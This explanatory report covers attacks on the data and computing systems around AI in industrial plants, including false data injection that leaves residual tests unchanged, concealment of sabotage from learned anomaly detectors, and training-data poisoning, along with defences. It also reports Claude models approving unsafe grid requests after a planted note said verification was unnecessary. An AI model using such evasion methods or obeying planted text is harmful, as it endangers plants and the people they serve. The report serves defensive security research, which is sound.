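# Attacks on the data and computing systems around AI in safety-critical industry

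## How AI is connected to an industrial plant, and what can fail around it

Power grids, waterworks, factories and chemical plants run on operational technology (OT): the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Many operators have added machine learning to these systems, mostly to forecast, inspect products and detect faults, and in some plants to adjust valves and pumps. The model depends on sensors, networks, databases, software packages, servers and memory. Someone who tampers with any of these can make the AI fail even if its developers chose and trained the model well.

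Much research on AI security concerns attacks on the model itself, such as inputs calculated to fool it. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States argue that ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to achieve the same end if the attacker already has access to the computers. They list five targets: the trained model, the data, the software, the environment in which the model runs, and the hardware. The need for access is a significant condition, because engineers designed many industrial networks to stand alone. However, remote connections and standard office technology have since exposed those networks, as Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*.

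### From the tank to the control room

In a water storage tank, for example, a sensor converts the water level into an electrical signal and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors in a fixed control loop. The PLC opens the inlet valve when the level is low and closes it when the level is high. This loop involves no AI. The PLC also reports the level to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) computer, which engineers use to program and command the PLCs. In the layout that Kravchik and colleagues describe, the sensors, actuators and PLCs are on one segment of the network, near the equipment. Another segment contains the SCADA computer, the operators' screen and the historian, a database that stores the plant's past measurements and equipment states.

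From here the level reaches the AI by a slow path and a fast one. On the slow path, engineers export past records from the historian into a training store. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that such a store may also hold archived sensor traces, alarm logs, material from engineering workstations, operators' annotations and the output of automatic cleaning programs. Cleaning can change the data considerably. For their experiments on water-treatment records, the researchers removed the timestamps, dropped invalid rows, discarded seven signals that never changed and rescaled the remaining 44 to run from 0 to 1. The data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects, moves, cleans and stores data before a model trains on it or uses it. A training program then fits a model to the prepared data and saves the model as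 a file of numerical weights.

On the fast path, live measurements go through the same scaling and then to an inference server, the software that holds the trained model and returns its predictions on request. The server may run beside the machine, in a remote data centre or somewhere in between. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) calls these locations the edge, the cloud and the fog, respectively. The prediction appears on a screen as a forecast, a recommendation or an alarm, or goes back to the PLC as a command. The software, servers and hardware that load the model, feed it data and deliver its outputs make up the runtime system.

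Engineers often draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the company's offices at the top. In December 2025, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published joint guidance that maps typical uses of AI to these levels.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Typical place of AI |
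|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of the data that models train on and check for deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that pick out early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
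| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Most of the AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models, while language models are mostly used at the top, on data exported from the plant. None of the examples at levels 2 and 3 sends a command to equipment, but some plants already use AI that does.

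### AI that advises and AI that acts

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand on a grid with a great deal of solar power. Its control room uses a model from the non-profit Open Climate Fix as an advisory system to forecast solar output. According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the service collects Met Office weather predictions, European satellite images and live solar output figures, and stores them in Amazon's cloud. The forecast was displayed on a large screen in the control room for more than two years, and engineers consulted it daily. According to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), it informs how much reserve capacity NESO buys. It does not switch any equipment on or off. Errors of a gigawatt occurred on 23% of days with an earlier forecast and on 5% with the new one. A tampered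 forecast could bring the large errors back and lead staff to buy the wrong amount of reserve without knowing it.

K-water, South Korea's public water company, uses AI to control equipment directly. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a company presentation, describes a programme that covers 43 treatment plants. Models read a real-time database, calculate a prediction every one to five minutes and set valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. Much like the tank example, one model uses the flow in and out of the plant and the level of the treated-water tank to set the inlet valves. Another sorts the raw water into ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, then predicts and applies a dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together. Operators who worked from laboratory tests took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change.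 K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes the same path, from sensors through SCADA to pumps that the AI turns on and off. An account by the American Water Works Association (AWWA) of its leaders' visit to the Hwaseong plant confirms what the AI controls, but a visit provides little evidence of how well the AI copes with bad data. The same plants also have advisory AI, which analyses pump-motor vibration and raises an alarm if it finds a fault.

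At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents directly control acid gas removal, the step that strips acidic gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Yokogawa (2025), the supplier, trained them in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. In initial results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam, and operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation is still under way. Operators who intervene less often also have fewer chances to notice something odd in the process.

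CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passive from active AI in much the same way. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. With an active system, trouble can escalate before operators notice it, so the agencies advise limiting AI control without a human in the loop. Human review can still miss a false measurement, because an operator who checks the AI's advice against a screen that uses the same measurement will find that the two agree.

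### Model errors and failures around a sound model

A model error occurs when a model receives accurate, timely data and runs on computers that work properly, but still gives a wrong answer. A common cause is drift, in which conditions in the plant come to differ from those in the training data, for example after the operator installs a larger pump. In a failure around the model, the model would have answered correctly if it had received the right input and run as intended.

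Smith and Ingram warn of attacks on data scaling. Suppose the data pipeline divides the tank level by 1,000 mm, so that 700 mm reaches the model as 0.7. If someone changes the divisor to 1,400 mm, the model receives 0.5, the value for a half-full tank, even though the sensor, the PLC and the model all work correctly. Such failures can also happen without an attacker. NESO reports that a bug made results differ between a local machine with several processors and a cloud machine with one, and that small pieces of the code broke in a leap year.

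Engineers can often tell whether an error came from the model or from the systems around it by replaying the true measurements through a trusted copy of the model on a clean machine. If the output is correct, the fault was in the surrounding systems. This test is not enough if an attacker has poisoned the model by tampering with its training data to make it behave as they want. A poisoned model also errs on a clean machine, so investigators have to look for the cause in the training data.

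The next table follows the tank level along its route and marks where an attacker could intervene.

| Point on the route | What an attacker could alter | What an attacker could delay or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and its link to the PLC | The level that both the PLC and the AI receive | The signal, leaving an old value in place |
| PLC | The value it reports or the command it sends to the valve | The control loop |
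| Link from PLC to SCADA | Values and commands in transit | Updates to the screen and the historian |
| Historian | Past records | Recording |
| Data pipeline and training store | Labels, scaling, the choice of records | Retraining, leaving an outdated model in service |
| Model file | The weights, or the whole file | Loading of the model |
| Inference server | Inputs, settings or answers | Answers, through overload or shutdown |
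| Operator screen or command link | The displayed state or the command | An alarm or a correction |

A correct answer can still do harm if it comes late. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a camera model that inspects products on a moving line. If it processes images more slowly than the line moves, defective products may get through uninspected. Smith and Ingram include slowing a system down among attackers' aims, along with flooding its users with false positives. How much a delay matters depends on what the AI does. NESO's forecasting service was available more than 99.5% of the time, which allows for up to 44 hours a year without a forecast. Grid operators can probably manage without forecasts for that long, but a chemical dosing loop that lost its controller for as long would need something else to take over immediately.

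### Functional safety and cybersecurity

Engineers dealt with dangerous failures long before plants used AI. Functional safety is the engineering of equipment so that faults do not lead to physical harm. For example, a safety instrumented system has its own sensors and actuators and can shut a process down. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems.

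A backup level sensor is a strong defence against wear but a weak one against sabotage. If each of two sensors fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, which is a very good result for functional safety. But an attacker can make both fail together. Kravchik and colleagues observe that related sensors have the same location and protection, and commonly the same supply chain, so an adversary who can reach one can reach them all.

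### How an anomaly detector raises an alarm

An anomaly detector is one way to notice tampering. It is a model that learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it. This suits industry because plants have plenty of records of normal operation but few of attacks.

Kravchik and colleagues work with autoencoders, neural networks that squeeze a stretch of recent measurements into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuild the original from it. After training on normal operation, the network rebuilds familiar behaviour well and unfamiliar behaviour badly. The rebuilt figure serves as the expected value, and the residual is the difference between the measurement and that value. With many signals, the detector takes the largest residual at each moment *k*:

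r(k) = max over all signals of |expected value − measurement|

It raises an alarm only when r(k) exceeds a threshold, τ, for all of the last *W* readings.

Suppose that τ is 50 mm, *W* is 3 and the tank level is the only signal. The expected values are 620, 625 and 630 mm, and the sensor reports 700 mm each time. The residuals are 80, 75 and 70 mm. The smallest exceeds 50 mm, so the alarm sounds. If the third reading were 640 mm, its residual would be 10 mm and the alarm would not sound. A longer window reduces false alarms from brief spikes but delays detection and can miss a short attack. A higher threshold also reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

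A large residual can come from an attack, a worn pump, a broken sensor or a legitimate way of running the plant that was missing from the training data, and the residual alone does not identify which. A small residual shows only that the measurements fit together as they did during training, so they may still be false.

### The SWaT testbed

Much of the experimental evidence on these detectors comes from one small plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages: intake, chemical pre-treatment, ultrafiltration, dechlorination under ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis and storage for distribution. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran the plant continuously for eleven days, seven in normal operation and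 four with attacks. The historian logged 51 sensor readings and actuator states once a second.

The team reports 36 attacks, 26 of them on a single point in a single stage. In one attack, they shut off the pump that empties the first tank and held the tank's reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make it overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. In another, they raised the reported level of a later tank to 1,100 mm. The PLC responded to the false high reading by running a pump while the real level fell below the low mark. Given enough time, the tank would have run low enough to damage the pumps.

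iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the official page for the dataset, gives 41 attacks instead of 36. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) lists five of the numbered attacks as having no physical impact, which probably accounts for the difference.

Goh and colleagues assumed the attacker had already got in, and they replaced sensor values in packets on the network between the PLCs and the SCADA computer. Their data can therefore show what an attack does to the measurements and whether a detector catches it, but not how hard it is to break into a working plant.

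### Counting alarms and misses

Researchers score a detector by comparing its alarms with the known attacks. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks or faults that the detector misses. The F1 score is a number from 0 to 1 that combines how many attacks are caught with how many alarms are correct:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Take a test with 20 attacks and two imaginary detectors.

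| Detector | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 score | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.67 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 | 50% |

A and B have the same F1 score, but B misses twice as many attacks. Operators who worry more about missed attacks than false alarms would choose A, but they could not make that choice from the F1 score alone.

A detector's score also depends on whether records, windows of records or whole attacks are counted. A 12-minute attack on SWaT fills 720 one-second records. A detector that raises no alarm for the first nine minutes and then alarms until the end has detected the attack but missed 75% of its records. Ozbek and colleagues score most of their detectors record by record, but score one on windows of 30 records, where a single attacked record marks the whole window as an attack. They caution that a false negative means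 something different in each case. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* counts an alert as correct up to 15 minutes after an attack has ended, by which time a tank may already have overflowed.

Test data also contain a far higher share of attacks than is likely in a working plant. About 12% of the SWaT records, which Ozbek and colleagues use for most of their detectors, are attack records. On such data, a detector that misses a quarter of attack records and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones would have an F1 score of about 0.82. If only one record in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector would produce roughly 10,000 false alarms for every 75 correct ones, and its F1 score would fall below 0.02.

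## False measurements reaching a running model

A sound model gives a wrong answer if it receives false measurements. An attacker can cause this by altering or delaying measurements, giving them the wrong timestamps, or replaying old ones.

### Altered, replayed, delayed and mistimed data

The effect of an altered value depends on where the attacker changes it. A false level reading inserted before the PLC misleads both the controller and the AI, whereas one inserted between the PLC and the SCADA computer leaves the control loop working on the true level. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes test cases of both kinds, built from records of the SWaT water-treatment testbed. In some, the supervisory records look normal while the control-layer records still contain the attack values. Comparing the two sets of records should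 expose a change made between the PLC and SCADA, but not one made at the sensor, because both sets would then contain the same false reading.

Network monitoring often misses an altered value too, since the message still has its usual sender, length and timing. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, using real traffic in a protocol that electrical substations use and a detector that read only message headers. Depending on the attack, the detector flagged 87 to 98% of the two-minute windows in which an attacker changed the pattern of traffic, but only 11 to 35% of those in which an attacker changed values.

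In a replay attack, the attacker records readings while the plant runs normally and sends them again during the sabotage, as the Stuxnet malware did in Iran. The attacker doesn't need to understand the plant well to do this. The old readings are genuine and consistent with one another, so they look normal to an operator and don't trigger most detectors.

A delayed reading is also a genuine measurement. Suppose the tank level rises by 10 mm a minute and each reading arrives three minutes late. The AI receives a level that is 30 mm too low, and if it controls the inlet valve, it will close the valve three minutes late. A check that the value is within the sensor's normal range will not detect the delay.

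Wrong timestamps do damage when a model combines several signals. Suppose the inlet valve opens at 10:00 but the flow meter's clock is one minute fast. The data pipeline then pairs a rising water level with zero flow for the first minute, and an anomaly detector may raise an alarm although the water is flowing normally. An attacker could use such alarms to persuade staff to raise the alarm threshold or ignore the detector.

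Changing only the timing of packets can also hide an attack from software that monitors network traffic. Such software commonly counts and measures packets in fixed time windows. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) shifted an attacker's packets by up to a second, without changing their contents, so that some fell into a neighbouring two-second window. In one dataset, the detectors then missed 85 to 96% of the slow denial-of-service windows they had previously caught. In another, the same shifts had almost no effect on the detection of flooding, scanning or password attacks. Part of the success came from windows that lost all their packets, leaving the detector nothing to classify. The study used recorded traffic, and its results do not carry over directly to detectors that read tank levels or pressures.

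### False data that leave the residual unchanged

Grid operators have long had a test for bad measurements. A control centre uses readings from many meters to estimate a smaller number of quantities that describe the state of the grid, mainly voltage angles. Since there are more meters than unknowns, a faulty meter's reading usually conflicts with the others, which is how the test detects it. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass this test and still change the estimate.

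In the simplified "DC" model of a grid, the measurements are

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x the n unknown state variables and e the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on each state variable, and follows from the layout of the grid and the impedance of its lines. The control centre calculates the estimate

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the length of that vector exceeds a threshold.

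Now the attacker chooses any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The terms in c cancel. The estimate moves by exactly the amount the attacker chose, while the residual stays as it was.

For example, if three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, H is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of their readings.

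| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One meter raised by 9 | 109, 100, 100 | 103 | 6, −3, −3 | 7.3 |
| All three raised by 9 | 109, 109, 109 | 109 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, the operator would catch the change to one meter but not the much more damaging change to all three. The attack also works when the honest readings differ slightly, as real readings always do. If they were 101, 99 and 100, the residuals would be 1, −1 and 0, and adding 9 to each reading would leave the residuals unchanged.

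### The knowledge and access this requires

The attacker needs to know H and control the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call both requirements strong in the journal version of the paper. A grid's layout changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in substations protected against intruders, although an attacker could instead change the readings on their way to the estimator.

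In a large grid, an attacker needs to control a smaller share of the meters than the three-meter example suggests. Each state variable affects only a few nearby measurements, so most entries of Hc are zero. In simulations of a standard 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. Liu and colleagues also proved that anyone who controls more than m − n meters can construct some attack that passes the test. With three meters and one unknown, m − n is 2, so controlling all three is enough.

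The DC model is an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids. Hoque and colleagues confirm that false data built from it do not in general pass a test based on the full alternating-current equations. But an attacker who has the full model can choose a false but physically possible state of the grid, calculate what every meter would read in that state, and send those readings. In their simulation of a 14-node grid, this again left the residual unchanged. A better grid model therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

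An attack that passes the test may still fail in the control room. Liu and colleagues point out that staff there take part in most decisions and that experienced operators may notice something wrong.

### Hiding sabotage from a learned detector

An anomaly detector trained on plant records has no explicit measurement matrix H, but its alarm also depends on a residual. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could sabotage a water system and hide the evidence from a detector built on an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its own input. In this kind of attack, called a concealment attack, the attacker alters measurements sent to a running detector so that harmful activity looks normal.

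They used two sets of data. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network with 43 variables, recorded every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a real testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors, recorded every second. They compared three methods:

- **Replay** sends readings from the same hour on an earlier, normal day. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector.
- **The iterative attack** repeatedly changes the reading with the largest residual until the detector's score falls below the threshold. The attacker needs a working copy of the detector and its settings.
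- **The learning-based attack** uses the attacker's own autoencoder, trained on intercepted normal traffic, to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The attacker needs the traffic but not the detector.

The table gives the share of attack records that the detector caught. In the cases with one PLC, the attacker could change only the readings that passed through that controller.

| What the attacker could change and read | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
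|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no concealment) | None | 60% | 68% |
| All sensors | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All sensors | Iterative | 14% | 7% |
| All sensors | Learning-based | 14% | 31% |
| One PLC's sensors; could read all | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| One PLC's sensors; could read all | Iterative | 34% | 12% |
| One PLC's sensors; could read all | Learning-based | 34% | 36% |
| One PLC's sensors; could read only those | Learning-based | 39% | 45% |

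The detector missed 40% of BATADAL attack records and 32% of WADI ones before anyone tried to hide them. When the attacker controlled every sensor, plain replay worked as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. It did much worse when the attacker controlled only some sensors, because the replayed readings didn't fit the current readings from the others. On BATADAL, replay made detection more likely than no concealment unless the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 sensors. The other two methods avoid this weakness by adjusting the false readings to fit the genuine ones. The learning-based attack still cut detection on WADI to 24% with only 5% of the normal records, or 16 hours of data.

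Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and physically manipulated the testbed's actuators in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the iterative or the learning-based method was used to conceal them. The trial shows that a laptop can calculate convincing false readings faster than the plant produces real ones. Because the researchers simulated the tampering with sensor values, the trial does not show how hard it would be to intercept the plant's messages.

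One countermeasure is to train the detector on falsified examples. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this on SWaT data in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. Their method finds the inputs that most affect a classifier's answer and changes them in small steps. They generated 112,480 such samples from attack records, added them to 410,400 normal records and trained three types of classifier. They report that the best was 95% accurate and raised no false alarms, but it missed 19,840 of 53,900 attack records (37%). A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, labelled every record normal and still had 88% accuracy, because 88% of the records were normal.

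The F1 scores in that study also overstate how well the classifiers detect attacks. They are 0.97 for the best classifier and 0.94 for the random forest because they treat normal records as the positive class. Calculated for attack records, they would be 0.77 and 0. The researchers also made their training samples from the same attack records they later used for testing, so the classifiers might do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The experiment measures whether falsified samples are useful for training, but not how many would get past a detector.

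Hoque and colleagues measured evasion on the simulated 14-node grid. They limited the attacker to false data that matched a possible state of the grid, and searched for the version their detector was most likely to accept. The detector caught 26% of these attacks, and 53% after they added such attacks to its training data.

Tests with random errors can overstate how well a detector protects against deliberate manipulation. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) used records from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Models judged the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, and a detector checked whether the channels agreed. The detector flagged 83% of random corruptions of a single channel. The researchers then examined whether someone who controlled a group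 of one to four channels could change one of the four judgements. In 65% of the combinations, they found a direction in which small changes would shift the judgement and leave the detector's residual practically unchanged.

The rig's measurements were real, but the researchers altered them afterwards on a computer. When they made tailored changes to one or two channels, 12 to 17% of cases produced a falsely reassuring answer, such as a healthy cooler when the real one had deteriorated. About half of all the tailored changes set off an alarm.

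### A grid safety check that shared the false data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) shows how false measurements can affect an automatic safety check on an AI's proposals. The experiment simulated a local distribution grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. An AI agent or other program requests that some installations be allowed to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A safety gate calculates the result with a computer model of the grid and approves the request only if every voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value. The gate and the requesting program use the same estimate of the grid's state.

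The simulated attacker controlled the data that the solar installations report through their vendors' cloud services. Such access is plausible because a 2025 disclosure, cited by Xia, listed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors. The gate rejected 99% of the unsafe requests when the data was accurate but approved 95% of them when it was false, and its tests for bad measurements did not detect the false data. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically only about half a per cent.

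The attack worked so well because few other measurements were taken near the solar installations. This is like having only one meter in the three-meter example, so the estimate always equals the reading and the residual is always zero. The 95% applies to requests that Xia placed close to the voltage limit. A request far above the limit would be harder to disguise.

### How physics limits the attacker

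To go unnoticed, false readings have to be physically consistent with the readings that the attacker cannot change. For example, in a tank with a floor of one square metre, each litre raises the level by 1 mm. If 30 litres a minute flow in and 20 flow out, the level must rise by 10 mm a minute. An attacker who holds the reported level steady for 12 minutes leaves it 120 mm below the level that the flows imply. The attacker can hide this by reporting an inflow of 20 litres a minute, but a meter further upstream may show that 30 litres a minute left the previous stage. The attacker then has to keep changing readings until they are consistent with all the unaltered ones.

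The attacker also faces smaller constraints. A pump is either on or off, and its speed must be zero when it is off. The learning-based attack by Erba and colleagues includes a step that corrects such details, since a neural network might otherwise output a value of 0.4 for a pump's on/off state. The attacker must also finish the calculation before the next reading is due.

Some attackers try to remove the effects of their sabotage from the reported data as they occur, which requires a good model of how the plant responds. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes a simulation of such an attack, in which the altered readings hid these effects. A detector that looks for changes in the structure of a series of measurements still crossed its threshold shortly after the attack began.

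Going slowly makes the attacker's task easier. In each of five runs in *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026), an attacker increased a disturbance in steps. The detectors caught the first step, to 0.5%, every time. They always missed the next steps, to 1% and 2%, because these looked like the plant's usual settling after a change. They always caught the step to 4%, which was too large to hide. Physics and detection together therefore limit quick harm much more tightly than slow harm.

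### Independent measurements

The most direct defence is a measurement that reaches the operator by a route the attacker does not control. Xia added smart-meter readings from homes and solar connections to the safety gate. Before approving a request, the gate took up to four of these readings, added the voltage rise it expected, and checked the sum against the limit. Unsafe approvals under false data fell from 95% to 3%.

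Having the gate take a second reading from the solar installations through the same channel was almost useless, because the attacker sent the same false values again. The gate approved between 82% and 94% of unsafe requests, depending on how it used the second reading.

How the operator uses an independent reading also matters. Xia fed the four smart-meter readings into the state estimator with the other measurements. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator let through 32% of unsafe ones and the direct check let through 8%. The estimator averaged the genuine readings with false ones, so they moved the result only about a sixth of the way back to the true value.

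Smart meters made the gate less available to safe requests. It rejected 22% of them with the meters, compared with 3% without, because meter errors pushed some safe cases over the limit. With one meter per request, 19% of unsafe requests got through. Using sixteen meters reduced this to 0.2%, but the gate then rejected 37% of safe requests. These figures would probably be better in normal operation, where fewer requests come close to the limit.

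Independent meters don't protect the gate if another part of its calculation still depends on the attacker's data. An early version of the gate based the expected voltage rise on the solar installations' reported output. An attacker could make the rise look small by reporting that the installations were already near full power, and 87% of unsafe requests passed. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from limits the operator had set. Attacks designed against the corrected gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through. The meters also rely on the operator's records. If the records assign a solar installation to the wrong phase of the three-phase supply, the mistake affects both which meters are chosen and how they are read. With this kind of error, 12% of unsafe requests passed even with an extra check.

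Xia also let three of Anthropic's Claude models make the decisions without a gate. They could check the smart meters and did so in 89 to 100% of episodes. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under false data broke the voltage limit. But in safe conditions they released only 68 to 76% of the power requested. The check was also voluntary, and after the models were given a planted note that verification was unnecessary, two of the three approved a total of three unsafe requests.

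### Physical consistency checks

Operators can often use sensors they already have to detect some false measurements. A program can compare the change in a tank's level with the flow in and out, or the power entering a line with the power leaving it. These checks need little computing power, but engineers have to write and maintain them, updating them whenever the pipework or wiring changes.

Small errors limit their precision. In the example tank, an inflow meter that reads 1% high at 30 litres a minute adds 0.3 mm a minute to the expected level, or 432 mm in a day. Engineers therefore have to compare levels and flows over short periods and allow some tolerance. If they allow 1 mm a minute, an attacker who knows this can hide a drift of 60 mm an hour.

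Software can also learn which values occur together. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests on a simulated 118-node grid while an attacker slowly shifted a voltage angle. A temporal test predicted the next value from the recent trend, and a combination test measured how far the whole estimated state was from the combinations of values seen in normal operation. The temporal test adapted to slow changes and began to classify them as normal, but the distance measured by the combination test kept growing. When the angle shifted by 0.05 degrees per step, the combination test caught every attack. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48%, and the temporal test caught 14%.

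It has the same weakness as the residual test. An attacker who changes several values together to resemble another normal operating state can stay close to the learned combinations. Consistency checks mainly raise the number of measurements an attacker has to control, and an attacker who controls them all, as in the three-meter example, can still evade the checks.

### Sensor fingerprints

Every sensor adds noise to its readings, in a pattern that depends on the device and how it is installed. Engineers can record this pattern when the plant is known to be free of tampering and later check that it is still there. A false signal from a computer may be too smooth or have the wrong kind of noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) applies a related idea to power grids, where missing noise can reveal false data generated by a neural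 network.

Checking a sensor by its noise fingerprint requires readings that are frequent and precise enough to preserve the noise. A data historian that stores rounded values or one-minute averages may have removed it. Staff also have to record a new fingerprint when they replace or recalibrate a sensor, because otherwise an ordinary repair could look like an attack. They also have to allow for changes in the fingerprint with age and operating conditions.

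A fingerprint offers little protection against replay, because the sensor's old readings contain its own noise. It also does not help if the attacker adds a constant to the live signal, because adding 200 mm to every level reading leaves the small fluctuations unchanged. It does not help against physical tampering either, such as heating a temperature sensor, since the genuine device produces the false reading.

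### Test signals added to commands

An operator can detect replayed measurements through physical watermarking, which means adding small, random changes to the commands sent to equipment and checking that the measurements respond. Replayed measurements reflect an earlier pattern of changes, so they will not match the current one.

Suppose the controller moves a valve's opening +1, −1, −1 and +1% from its normal setting, and each per cent changes the flow by 2 litres a minute. A simple score multiplies each change in the command by the matching change in flow and adds the products.

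| Data that reach the operator | Deviations in flow (litres a minute) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Live readings | +2, −2, −2, +2 | 8 |
| Replay from a day with the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1 | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 |
| Live readings with 9 added to each | +11, +7, +7, +11 | 8 |

The score detects the replay but not the constant error, because readings with a constant error still contain the plant's live response to the signal. An attacker who can see the commands and has a good model of the plant could also calculate the correct response and add it to old data. The signal therefore has to be unpredictable, and the attacker must not be able to read it in time.

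The test makes control slightly worse and may increase wear on valves and pumps. A larger signal is easier to detect above the noise but disturbs the process more, and some processes can tolerate little deliberate disturbance.

Xia tested a method related to random watermarking, but not a random watermark itself. The gate first applied a quarter or half of the requested increase in solar power and compared the change in voltage with its prediction. Used alone against false data, this made almost no difference, and 94% of unsafe requests still passed, because the attacker had hidden the true voltage level but the voltage still changed by the amount the gate predicted. The method did help when the operator's records assigned a solar installation to the wrong phase, reducing unsafe approvals from 42% to 21%. In about one in a thousand of those cases, the test itself pushed the voltage over the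 limit.

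## Poisoned training data and retraining

A false reading can do damage long after it reaches a running model, because the historian stores it and engineers may later train a model on it. An attacker can poison a model by corrupting the archive that engineers use to build it, or by feeding false readings to a detector that automatically retrains on recent data. Corrupting the archive requires access to stored records, although a careless export can have the same effect without an attacker. Poisoning through retraining may require only access to a sensor or its cable.

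### Attack records in the training archive

Many anomaly detectors train only on records of normal operation. If attack records get mixed in with them, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal. Ozbek and colleagues describe how this can happen by accident, when an attack period has no label or the wrong start time, or when someone merges two exports carelessly. An intruder in the historian could also alter the stored values.

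The researchers tested eleven detectors on records from the SWaT testbed and contaminated the training data in three ways:

- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records that are closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise** changes existing normal records by small random amounts, typically 15% of each signal's standard deviation.

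The researchers added or altered a number of records equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the clean training data. For most detectors, 1% was about 46 minutes of attack records in 77 hours of normal operation. The validation and test data stayed clean. After each round of training, the researchers chose a new alarm threshold using the validation data, in which every attack was correctly labelled.

The table shows each detector's F1 score and share of missed attacks after training on clean data, then its lowest F1 score across the twelve contaminated conditions.

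| Detector | What it examines | Clean F1 | Missed when clean | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well it can rebuild a sequence of 30 records | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the record's surroundings are, compared with those of its 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | The angles between the record and 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
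| Autoencoder | How well it can rebuild a single record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| K-nearest neighbours | The distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Whether the record is inside a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
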